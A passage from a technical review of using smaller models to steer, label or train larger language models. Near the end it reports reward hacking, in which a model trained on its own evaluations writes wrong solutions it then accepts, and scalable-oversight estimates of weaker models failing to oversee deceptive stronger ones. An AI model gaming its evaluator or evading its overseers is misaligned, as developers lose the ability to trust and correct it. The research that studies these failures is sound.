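The data fit this account. Pairs in which the guide supplied more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. But limiting the guide's share didn't help. When the researchers rejected all guidance beyond 15% of tokens, arithmetic accuracy fell for all four pairs they tested, in one case from 67% to 58%. Frequent intervention therefore seems to be a symptom of poor guidance rather than its cause. Developers could still use it as a warning sign, since they can measure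 it on a small sample of prompts.

The researchers also concluded that mismatched vocabularies were not the cause, because pairs whose likely tokens overlapped more did no better. But the test was too weak to establish this, since with nine pairs only a correlation stronger than about 0.67 would have reached significance.

### Blending the guide's prediction with the target's

BlendIn keeps the 0.4 cut-off for when to intervene but mixes the two models' probabilities instead of copying the guide's word:

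$$P(v) = a\,P_g(v) + (1-a)\,P_b(v), \qquad a = \frac{\hat p_g}{\hat p_b + \hat p_g} + 0.1\,P_b(t_g)$$

Here $P_g$ and $P_b$ are the guide's and target's distributions, $\hat p_g$ and $\hat p_b$ are the probabilities of their top tokens, and $t_g$ is the guide's top token. The program caps $a$ at 1 and picks the most probable token in the mixture.

Suppose the target gives token X a probability of 0.30 and token Y 0.20, while the guide gives X 0.25 and Y 0.30. Nudging would write Y. BlendIn sets $a$ to 0.52, which gives X a score of 0.274 and Y 0.252, so it writes X. A guide with low confidence therefore no longer overrides the target. But if the guide gave Y a probability of 0.60 and X 0.10, Y would win easily even if it were wrong, because the method measures the guide's confidence, not its accuracy.

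On the full test sets, the gains nearly disappeared. Three pairs gained nothing on arithmetic, at most one point on TruthfulQA and at most two on XSTest, a set of safety prompts, all within the margins of error. The paper's figures also conflict. With Qwen guiding Llama, nudging scores 3% on XSTest in the sample and 52% on the full set, a gap too large to be due to sampling. BlendIn's full-set arithmetic score for the same pair is 29% in the main comparison and 12% in a check of its settings. The paper gives stronger evidence that results depend on the model pair than that blending fixes the problem.

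Guidance can work across model families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) uses proxy-tuning to steer Llama 3.1 8B with a tuned and an untuned OLMo 2 model, each with 1 billion parameters. The steered model consistently outperforms both the unsteered Llama and the small tuned model. Proxy-tuning may work better than nudging with a weak guide because it subtracts the untuned version's predictions, whereas nudging copies the guide's words directly.

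Too much guidance can also hurt performance when no smaller model is involved. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) steers a model using the contrast between two of its own predictions. The 1.4B model Ouro lost 8 points on arithmetic and 10 on programming at a guidance strength of 0.8, and 20 and 22 points at a strength of 1.0.

### Why implicit rewards learn the wording

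A guide's errors may come partly from the way it computes its reward. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same preference data and loss, so only the formula for the score differed.

An ordinary reward model reads the whole response and produces a hidden representation $h$, a list of numbers that encodes much of its meaning. The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$. To keep the algebra simple, they assumed that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. For an ordinary reward model, the change is proportional to

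$$h_{\bar y}\cdot\big(h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}\big)$$

The reward of $\bar y$ therefore rises if its representation is closer to that of the preferred response, even if the two share no words.

For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the training responses. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two contexts by a coefficient. For a token $a$ in $\bar y$ and a token $b$ in the preferred response, the coefficient is

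$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

Here $p$ is the model's next-token distribution at the training token's position, and $q$ is its distribution at the new token's position. The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. For the rejected response, the same terms have the opposite sign.

Suppose the model gives "agree" and "concur" a probability of 0.5 each in both contexts. If the preferred response contains "agree", the coefficient for another "agree" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5. For "concur" it is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5. Rewarding one word lowers the reward of its synonym because raising one word's probability lowers the other's.

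In a simplified case where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model never learns to rank tokens absent from the training data. Each training step adjusts only the output weights of the two tokens it compares. The probabilities of all other tokens rise or fall in proportion, so their order doesn't change and accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50%. An ordinary reward model can rank unseen tokens correctly if their representations are well organised.

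### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

To test this prediction, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, labelled as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these responses perfectly, including on new prompts. When the researchers reworded the responses, the ordinary reward models stayed at 100% accuracy, but the implicit reward models fell to about 2%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward models nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement, much as in the synonym example.

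Ordinary preference data contain far more varied wording. Six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters learned either from the chat preferences in UltraFeedback or from a set of mathematics solutions. The table gives the share of pairs each kind ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Ordinary reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
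| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics solutions | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In chat, the implicit rewards started with lower accuracy than the ordinary reward models, but they lost four points on reworded text while the ordinary models lost nearly nine. The implicit rewards' weakness in chat was therefore low accuracy overall, rather than a collapse under paraphrase. In mathematics, their accuracy fell to barely better than chance on solutions from another source. But implicit rewards trained on chat did better than ordinary reward models on mathematics and code. This advantage shows that implicit rewards don't fail on everything new, though Razin and colleagues don't explain it.

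Razin and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap. Removing the reference model from the implicit reward didn't close it, nor did giving the ordinary reward model the representations of all intermediate tokens. They also prove that a model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to the theory that implicit rewards suffer because the model must learn both. A model can score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one while raising the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the untuned model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the tuned one could recognise correct answers perfectly and still write one only about once in 45 million.

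*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, found a similar result with a published model. The implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B, tuned with DPO, ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly. InternLM2-7B-Reward, an ordinary reward model, ranked 61.9% correctly, and the newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ranked 70.0%. The models had different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the implicit reward formula alone.

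### A small pair scoring a larger model's text

A tuned and untuned pair computes this kind of implicit reward, and in steering it scores text that it would seldom have written. Razin and colleagues didn't test steering, but their paraphrase test suggests one way it could fail. If a larger model answers a familiar kind of question in different words, the pair could rank a good answer too low because the qualities it learned to reward appear in unfamiliar phrases.

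In the chat results, the implicit reward picked the better of two answers about 60% of the time on reworded text, and the ordinary reward model about 66%, compared with 50% for chance. Choosing between answers with 60% accuracy would help on average, which fits the modest gains in many benchmark tests. With more candidates or stronger guidance, over-optimisation would make the errors matter more.

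Sensitivity to wording should affect token-level reweighting differently. If tuning made the small model favour "Sure" and the target was about to write "Certainly", the pair's ratio favours "Sure" and may penalise "Certainly", even though both are equally good. The answer drifts toward the small model's vocabulary, which may partly explain the stock phrases that Liu and colleagues found on TruthfulQA. This drift usually does little harm, but it does more when the correct answer depends on a word unfamiliar to the small model. The formula applies any change that tuning made, so it can weaken safety tuning as well as strengthen it.

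One remedy is to have the large model generate candidate texts and the guide choose among them, as in best-of-$N$ sampling and chunk-level search. If the guide makes an error, it then selects one of the large model's weaker continuations rather than a token that neither model would normally generate. The candidates also share the large model's style, which should reduce differences in wording. Zhou and colleagues' results on strong chat models support this approach, but search still lowered some scores in Ding and colleagues' tests.

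Search isn't clearly better than token-level steering when the guide scores single tokens well. Using the same value model for both methods, Hu and colleagues matched best-of-8 by steering about 20% of tokens, and chunk-level search with eight candidates by steering 20% to 40%. They estimate that steering took a quarter to a half as much computation.

Another option is to replace the pair with an ordinary reward model trained on unfinished text. This avoids the dependence on exact tokens but loses the main advantage of a published pair, which is that it needs no further training. Razin and colleagues' results on mathematics and code also suggest that the reward model would sometimes be worse.

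### Tasks beyond the guide and targets that resist

None of these studies tests steering on a task where the target could produce both good and bad answers but the guide can't tell them apart. A guide's low benchmark score doesn't show whether it can steer the target well, because the guide may recognise good answers that it can't write, or help in some way other than judging answers.

Fei and colleagues report a case of the latter on a task that involves joining the last letters of several words. Gemma 2 27B solved 6.7% of the problems without guidance, and its 2B guide solved 4.7%. Together they solved 86.0%, more than the tuned 27B model's 82.0%. The large model evidently had the skill, and the small one supplied an answer format that let the large one work through the letters. With OLMo, the target, the guide and the combination all solved none of the problems.

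*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) offers indirect evidence that a small model's probabilities can contain useful information about a task it fails. On two commonsense benchmarks, small models that answered no better than chance still had losses that closely tracked those of large models. However, a small model that can predict how a large model will behave may not be able to judge whether the large model's answer is right.

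None of these studies steers a target that resists its guide, either. The closest experiment uses activation steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal activations instead of changing its output probabilities. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question. Llama 3.3 70B was asked about probability while being steered toward body positions. It began describing standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the mathematics.

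Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, and the four smaller models did so in fewer than 1%. Without steering, no model restarted in 7,892 trials. Instructing the 70B model to stop and return to the topic raised its rate to 14.8%.

Part of this behaviour could carry over to guidance by a small model. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered 70B model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself 7% to 13.5% of the time, so off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. A target model under token-level guidance also takes the guided text as input, and might abandon it. The experiment doesn't show deliberate resistance to oversight, because the steering was irrelevant to the task and the user wanted the model to return to the question.

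Guidance could also fail simply because the target is confident. If the target gives a harmful token a probability of 0.999 and a safe one 0.0005, the guide's ratio must favour the safe token by a factor of about 2,000 to make the two equally likely. Methods that act only on uncertain tokens would not intervene. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that tokens with low entropy can still have large effects later in a response.

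Research on scalable oversight, the supervision of stronger systems by weaker ones, addresses the adversarial case more directly. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that a weaker system that can judge a stronger one accurately could also give it useful feedback. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how often such judging succeeds as the gap in ability grows. It measures ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games for each loss. The study considers a chain in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer.

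At a gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in detecting hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These rates don't translate into success rates for steering, because a guide changes a target's output directly instead of judging an opponent's moves. But the games include systems that try to defeat their overseers, and no steering experiment described here used a target trained to do that.

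## Training on feedback from weaker or earlier models

Steering can fail because of the guide's signal or because of the decoding rule that applies it during generation. Training a strong model on the same signal removes the decoding rule, so a good result is evidence that the signal was informative. This training changes the weights of the strong model, which researchers call the student.

### A small model as preference labeller

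Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a model with 125 million parameters to label preference data for students up to a hundred times larger. They took 100,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, split them in half and ignored the human labels in the second half. The procedure has three steps:

1. Tune the small model, OPT-125M, on the preferred responses in the first half, then run DPO on the human labels there.
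2. For each pair in the second half, compute the small model's implicit reward for both responses and label the higher one as preferred.
3. Tune the student on the responses with that label, then run DPO on the newly labelled pairs.

For comparison, they trained each student on the same pairs with the original human labels. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward:

| Student | Labels from OPT-125M | Human labels |
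|---|---|---|
| OPT 1.3B | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| OPT 2.7B | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| OPT 6.7B | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| OPT 13B | 6.91 | 6.69 |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.52 | 8.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.90 | 7.19 |
| Gemma 7B | 7.49 | 7.28 |

The weak labels also did slightly better on summaries of Reddit posts. But when GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, the win rates were close to 50% for all five students tested. The two kinds of label therefore seem about equally useful, and the higher gold reward may not mean that people would prefer the answers.

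The labeller's size mattered little. With OPT 1.3B as the student, the gold reward was 4.84 with labels from OPT-125M, 4.78 with labels from another OPT 1.3B and 4.91 with labels from Llama 3 8B. The similar scores are not very surprising, because all three labellers had learned from the same human comparisons. Labels from GPT-4, which received only a prompt, led to a score of 4.52. On this dataset, then, learning the raters' preferences mattered more than general ability. The comparison used only the 1.3B student, and a larger one might have gained more from better labels.

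### Where weak and human labels disagree

OPT-125M agreed with the human label on only 60.6% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. The gold reward helps to explain how such labels could train an equally good student:

| | Share of pairs | Response the small model preferred | Other response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model and human agree | 60.6% | 5.93 | 3.66 | 2.27 |
| They disagree | 39.4% | 5.17 | 5.53 | −0.36 |

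The weak and human labels disagree mostly on responses of similar quality, where a wrong label does little harm. Over the dataset, the preferred response scores 1.23 higher than the rejected one with weak labels and 1.52 higher with human labels, so the weak labels keep about 80% of the difference in quality.

GPT-4 also had trouble judging the pairs on which the small model and the human disagreed. Tao and Li asked it ten times which response in each pair was better. On average, 84% of its answers matched its most common answer for the pair when the small model and the human agreed, compared with 66% when they disagreed. Ten random choices would give about 62%.

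When the small model's label differed from the human label, the gold reward matched the human label more often, but it matched the small model's in 44.3% of cases. Tao and Li take this as a sign that weak labels can surpass human judgement, which holds for individual pairs but not overall. If weak labels do train slightly better students, one possible reason is that a single small model labels similar pairs consistently, while crowd workers differ from one another.

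Tao and Li also trained a student only on the pairs where the small model contradicted the human. The student's gold reward was 4.01, compared with 2.22 for the pretrained model. This is weak evidence that the contradictory labels were useful, because the student had also had supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's responses. Both responses in these pairs were good on average, so imitating either would have helped.

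The 2023 weak-to-strong study found that weak supervision worked poorly for predicting human preferences. Tao and Li consider accuracy on noisy human labels a questionable measure, and they judge the text that the student writes instead. In their experiments, a labeller with 60.6% accuracy trained students that wrote good answers, so both findings can hold.

### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

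A developer might not need a labeller if the gap between two responses matters more than their quality. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, first tested this on a trivial feature, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO training that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, far beyond the training examples, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. The model had learned whether to write more or fewer headings from the difference between the paired answers.

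Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3 8B. Its original recipe used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of ratings from GPT-4o. They instead always labelled a 3B model's response as preferred and a 1.5B model's as rejected. Their model matched the original's average on 11 benchmarks, and generating the responses took about 6% as much computation.

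The effect of training on weaker models' responses depends on the training method. When Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preferences between such responses, its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO but fell to 56.1 with supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found the same contrast in reasoning. DPO on pairs from a weak 7B model helped about as much as DPO on pairs from DeepSeek-R1, but imitating the weak model's solutions made the student worse.

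Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple classifier. If one weak teacher is better than another, training on the difference between their labels will, with high probability, improve a student that is already stronger than both, even if each teacher's labels would be misleading alone.

### Reproducing a weak pair's log-ratio

A label records only which response won. Zhu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, use the size of the implicit reward as well. They train the student $\pi_\theta$ so that its own log-ratio to its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ matches that of a weak tuned and untuned pair, $\pi^{+}$ and $\pi^{-}$:

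$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi^{+}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{-}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the response's length. If the weak pair's log-ratio for a response is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the student's target is 4, so $1/\gamma$ acts as the guidance strength. Training needs only a set of responses, with no rejected alternatives. It also works on responses that raters had rejected, because the signal comes from the weak pair.

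Because the loss omits the normaliser, its targets are the student's original probabilities multiplied by the weak pair's ratios, which generally don't add up to one. No model can then match the targets for every possible response. A student can still match them on the training responses if the probabilities of other responses bring the total to one, but the loss doesn't directly control those other probabilities.

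In the main test, a 1.5B model from the Qwen2 family supplied the signal for a 7B one. Both had already been through their developer's tuning, and the weak model then received DPO on UltraFeedback:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B before DPO | 5.3% | 2.4% | 5.05 |
| 1.5B after DPO | 8.9% | 4.0% | 5.60 |
| 7B at the start | 30.7% | 39.7% | 7.19 |
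| 7B after DPO | 32.1% | 39.3% | 7.26 |
| 7B trained on the weak pair's log-ratio | 47.0% | 49.6% | 7.33 |

The student's average over five tests of knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics also rose, from 65.5 to 66.6. A 0.5B pair raised the 7B model to 45.0% on Arena-Hard, although DPO had not improved the 0.5B model. As in chunk-level search with the Tülu pair, tuning could make a small model better at scoring answers without making it better at writing them.

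Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the capacity to act on what it has learned, but they say they can't explain why the effect grows in the larger one. Part of the gain may come from amplifying the log-ratio. In a separate dialogue experiment, they set $\gamma$ to 0.1, which makes the student's target ten times the weak pair's log-ratio. DeRa had raised a DPO-tuned Qwen2.5 7B's AlpacaEval score by 11 points just by doubling that model's own log-ratio. A fairer comparison would therefore amplify the DPO-tuned 7B model too.

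The choice of pair also mattered. Using the difference between the 1.5B base model and its developer's fully tuned version raised the 7B base model's Arena-Hard score only from 7.7% to 9.3%.

### Rewarding the student's own samples

Both methods so far score responses that already exist. A steering guide has to score what the strong model writes, and Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, train under that condition. They take a small teacher before and after reinforcement learning, $\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}$ and $\pi_T$, and maximise

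$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}(y\mid x)}\right] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_S\big)$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student before training. The optimum is $\pi_S$ times the teacher's ratio raised to the power $1/\alpha$, which is the sequence-level target that steering methods try to approximate. In practice, training credits each token only with its own log-ratio and ignores its effect on later ones. The best next-token distribution is then the one that token-level reweighting uses at strength $1/\alpha$. Direct On-Policy Distillation is therefore close to storing proxy-tuning in the student's weights, and it lacks the same future correction.

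The main teacher was a 1.5B reasoning model from DeepSeek, and its version after reinforcement learning is called JustRL. Accuracy is an average over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher before reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 24.0% |
| Teacher after (JustRL) | 51.3% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, before and after training | 48.3% → 58.3% | 36.8% → 43.2% |
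| R1-Distill 7B, before and after training | 56.7% → 63.1% | 40.5% → 48.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, before and after training | 72.5% → 77.6% | 65.6% → 68.8% |

R1-Distill 7B and Qwen3 4B started out better than the teacher and still improved. When Feng and colleagues instead trained R1-Distill 7B to imitate JustRL directly, its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 56.7% to about 50%. The subtraction therefore matters in training as well as in steering.

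The researchers also studied when the signal becomes unreliable. Training on the first 2,048 tokens of each response gave Qwen3 1.7B an average accuracy of 48.8% after 40 steps, compared with 45.6% for training on about 6,000 tokens. They suggest that the small models become less familiar with the text late in a long answer, where their log-ratio can be large but meaningless. A higher reward did not always mean higher accuracy, and the best $\alpha$ differed between pairs of teacher and student. They therefore adjusted $\alpha$ during training, raising it when the average reward was positive and lowering it when negative.

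### Which differences carry over

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, varied all three models. The scores below are averages over eight mathematics competitions:

| First model in the ratio | Model it is divided by | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | 45.3 |
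| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B | 18.4 | 21.9 |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen3 4B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 4B after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | 1.8 | 8.5 |

Differences from reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning improved the Qwen3 8B student every time, while differences in size alone did little. The 8B student started at almost the same level as the untrained 4B model and ended only just above the best Qwen3 4B teacher in this table, which scored 44.7 by itself. Gains were much smaller in programming than in mathematics. The first combination in the table added 27 points in mathematics and 2 in code.

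In the third row, the signal that more than doubled Qwen3 8B's score left a model from the previous generation with almost no correct answers. Wu and colleagues found that the distance between the models' distributions didn't predict such failures, but that using a model from the student's own generation as the denominator partly repaired them. This repair is probably closer to ordinary imitation. If the denominator were the student's own starting version, the objective would reduce exactly to copying the teacher, and here the teacher was far better than the student.

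### The previous round as judge

A model's earlier version can also supply the feedback. In *self-rewarding* training, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, the current model judges the data that will train the next one. They first tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. Each round then has four steps:

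1. A separate, fixed chat model writes new prompts.
2. The current model writes four responses to each.
3. The same model grades every response from 0 to 5, three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The best and worst responses form a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs produces the next model.

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.9% after the initial tuning to 15.4% and then 20.4%. These figures are not corrected for answer length, so longer answers may account for some of the rise. The model also got better at grading, whereas a frozen reward model can't improve. But it did not get better at mathematics or logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

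### What the guarantees for this loop cover

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove bounds for a simplified loop. The reward for a response is the current model's own log-probability for it, $\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, instead of a written grade. Inserting this into the formula for the KL-penalised optimum shows what one perfect round does:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

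Each round makes likely responses more likely without changing their order. With $\beta = 1$ it squares every probability and rescales:

| | Wrong answer A | Right answer | Wrong answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 |
| After one round | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.181 |
| After two rounds | 0.575 | 0.337 | 0.088 |
| After three rounds | 0.732 | 0.251 | 0.017 |

The first model's uncertainty decreases, but its mistake about which answer is best becomes permanent. This meets the theorem's definition of success, which is that the final model is confident in its own most likely response.

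Let $\kappa_0$ be the average of $1/p$ over prompts, where $p$ is the probability that the first model gives its most likely response. It is 2.5 in the example and very large for an unsure model. Fu and colleagues first prove that a single round can fail. In the worst case, any method that uses $n$ samples leaves the model unsure on at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$ of the prompts, ignoring a factor that depends on the variety of models that training can produce.

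For $T$ rounds, the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{1}{m\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nc}} + g^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right), \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sqrt{nc}}}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that the model assigns to its top response on any prompt in any round, and $m$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. The proof assumes that both stay above zero, that the KL penalty is small, and that training can reach the ideal next model.

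The second term captures the first model's influence and shrinks exponentially with each round. With $n$ = 10,000 and $c$ = 0.01, each round divides it by about 3.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start. Their definitions weaken this conclusion, because $c$ includes the first model, so $\kappa_0$ can't exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the term that doesn't shrink, and unlimited rounds can at most halve the bound for a single round. The bound is also uninformative for long text, since $c$ is about $10^{-44}$ if the top response has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each.

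A written grade can change how responses are ranked, so the loop that Yuan and colleagues use could correct a first model's mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) kept training a model on its own evaluations long after its accuracy had stopped rising. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward continued to increase, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would accept when evaluating them. Supplying known answers for 1% of prompts prevented the collapse. In story writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) found that models trained on their own verification signal inserted stray symbols into the text.

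Developers can try to improve a model's judging of responses along with its writing of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own judgements and trains on the results. Nothing outside this loop checks whether the grades are right.

### Changing the weights or steering each answer

The main experiments in these training studies don't test steering with the same pair of models. Feng and colleagues group proxy-tuning with methods that combine models' weights, although it combines their output probabilities. They compare their own method with imitation and direct reinforcement learning, not with proxy-tuning. The nearest comparison is ThinkLogit's test on a 32B reasoning model, where steering with a 1.5B pair added 1.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.9 on AIME 2025. Direct On-Policy Distillation raised the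 7B model's scores by 6.4 and 8.3 points. The targets, guides and limits on answer length all differed, so the larger gains can't be credited to training alone.

Training R1-Distill 7B on the teacher's log-ratio took about 4 hours on eight A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Steering it with two 1.5B models instead would add roughly 43% to the computation for every token, judging by parameter counts. Training would therefore use less computation overall once the 7B model had done about 75 GPU-hours of ordinary generation, which a widely used model reaches quickly. Both methods first require the two 1.5B models. In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 5,100 GPU-hours on the 1.5B model and about twice that on the 7B model, so either method saves much more computation over reinforcement learning on the 7B model when someone has already published the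 small pair.

Steering is easier to adjust and undo than training, because a developer can change the guidance strength for each request. After training, a developer can return to a saved copy of the original model or use DeRa to weaken the whole change, but neither option removes one unwanted behavior while keeping the rest of what the model learned. This is a bigger problem when training combines several guides. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on signals from two teachers in sequence, and removing the first teacher's influence afterwards would mean repeating the second stage.

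Steering does not in itself stop a model from exploiting the model that judges it. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), when one model repeatedly revises its output to win another model's approval, the score can rise while the quality falls, even though neither model's weights change.

*Allspark* (2026) combines the two approaches by training only the small model. Two copies of it take turns extending one chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning updates one copy, while the other stays frozen and gives the final answer. A larger frozen model then replaces the frozen copy, and the trained copy influences it through the text they share. This method doesn't require training the large model or access to its probabilities, but it needs the small model for every answer.
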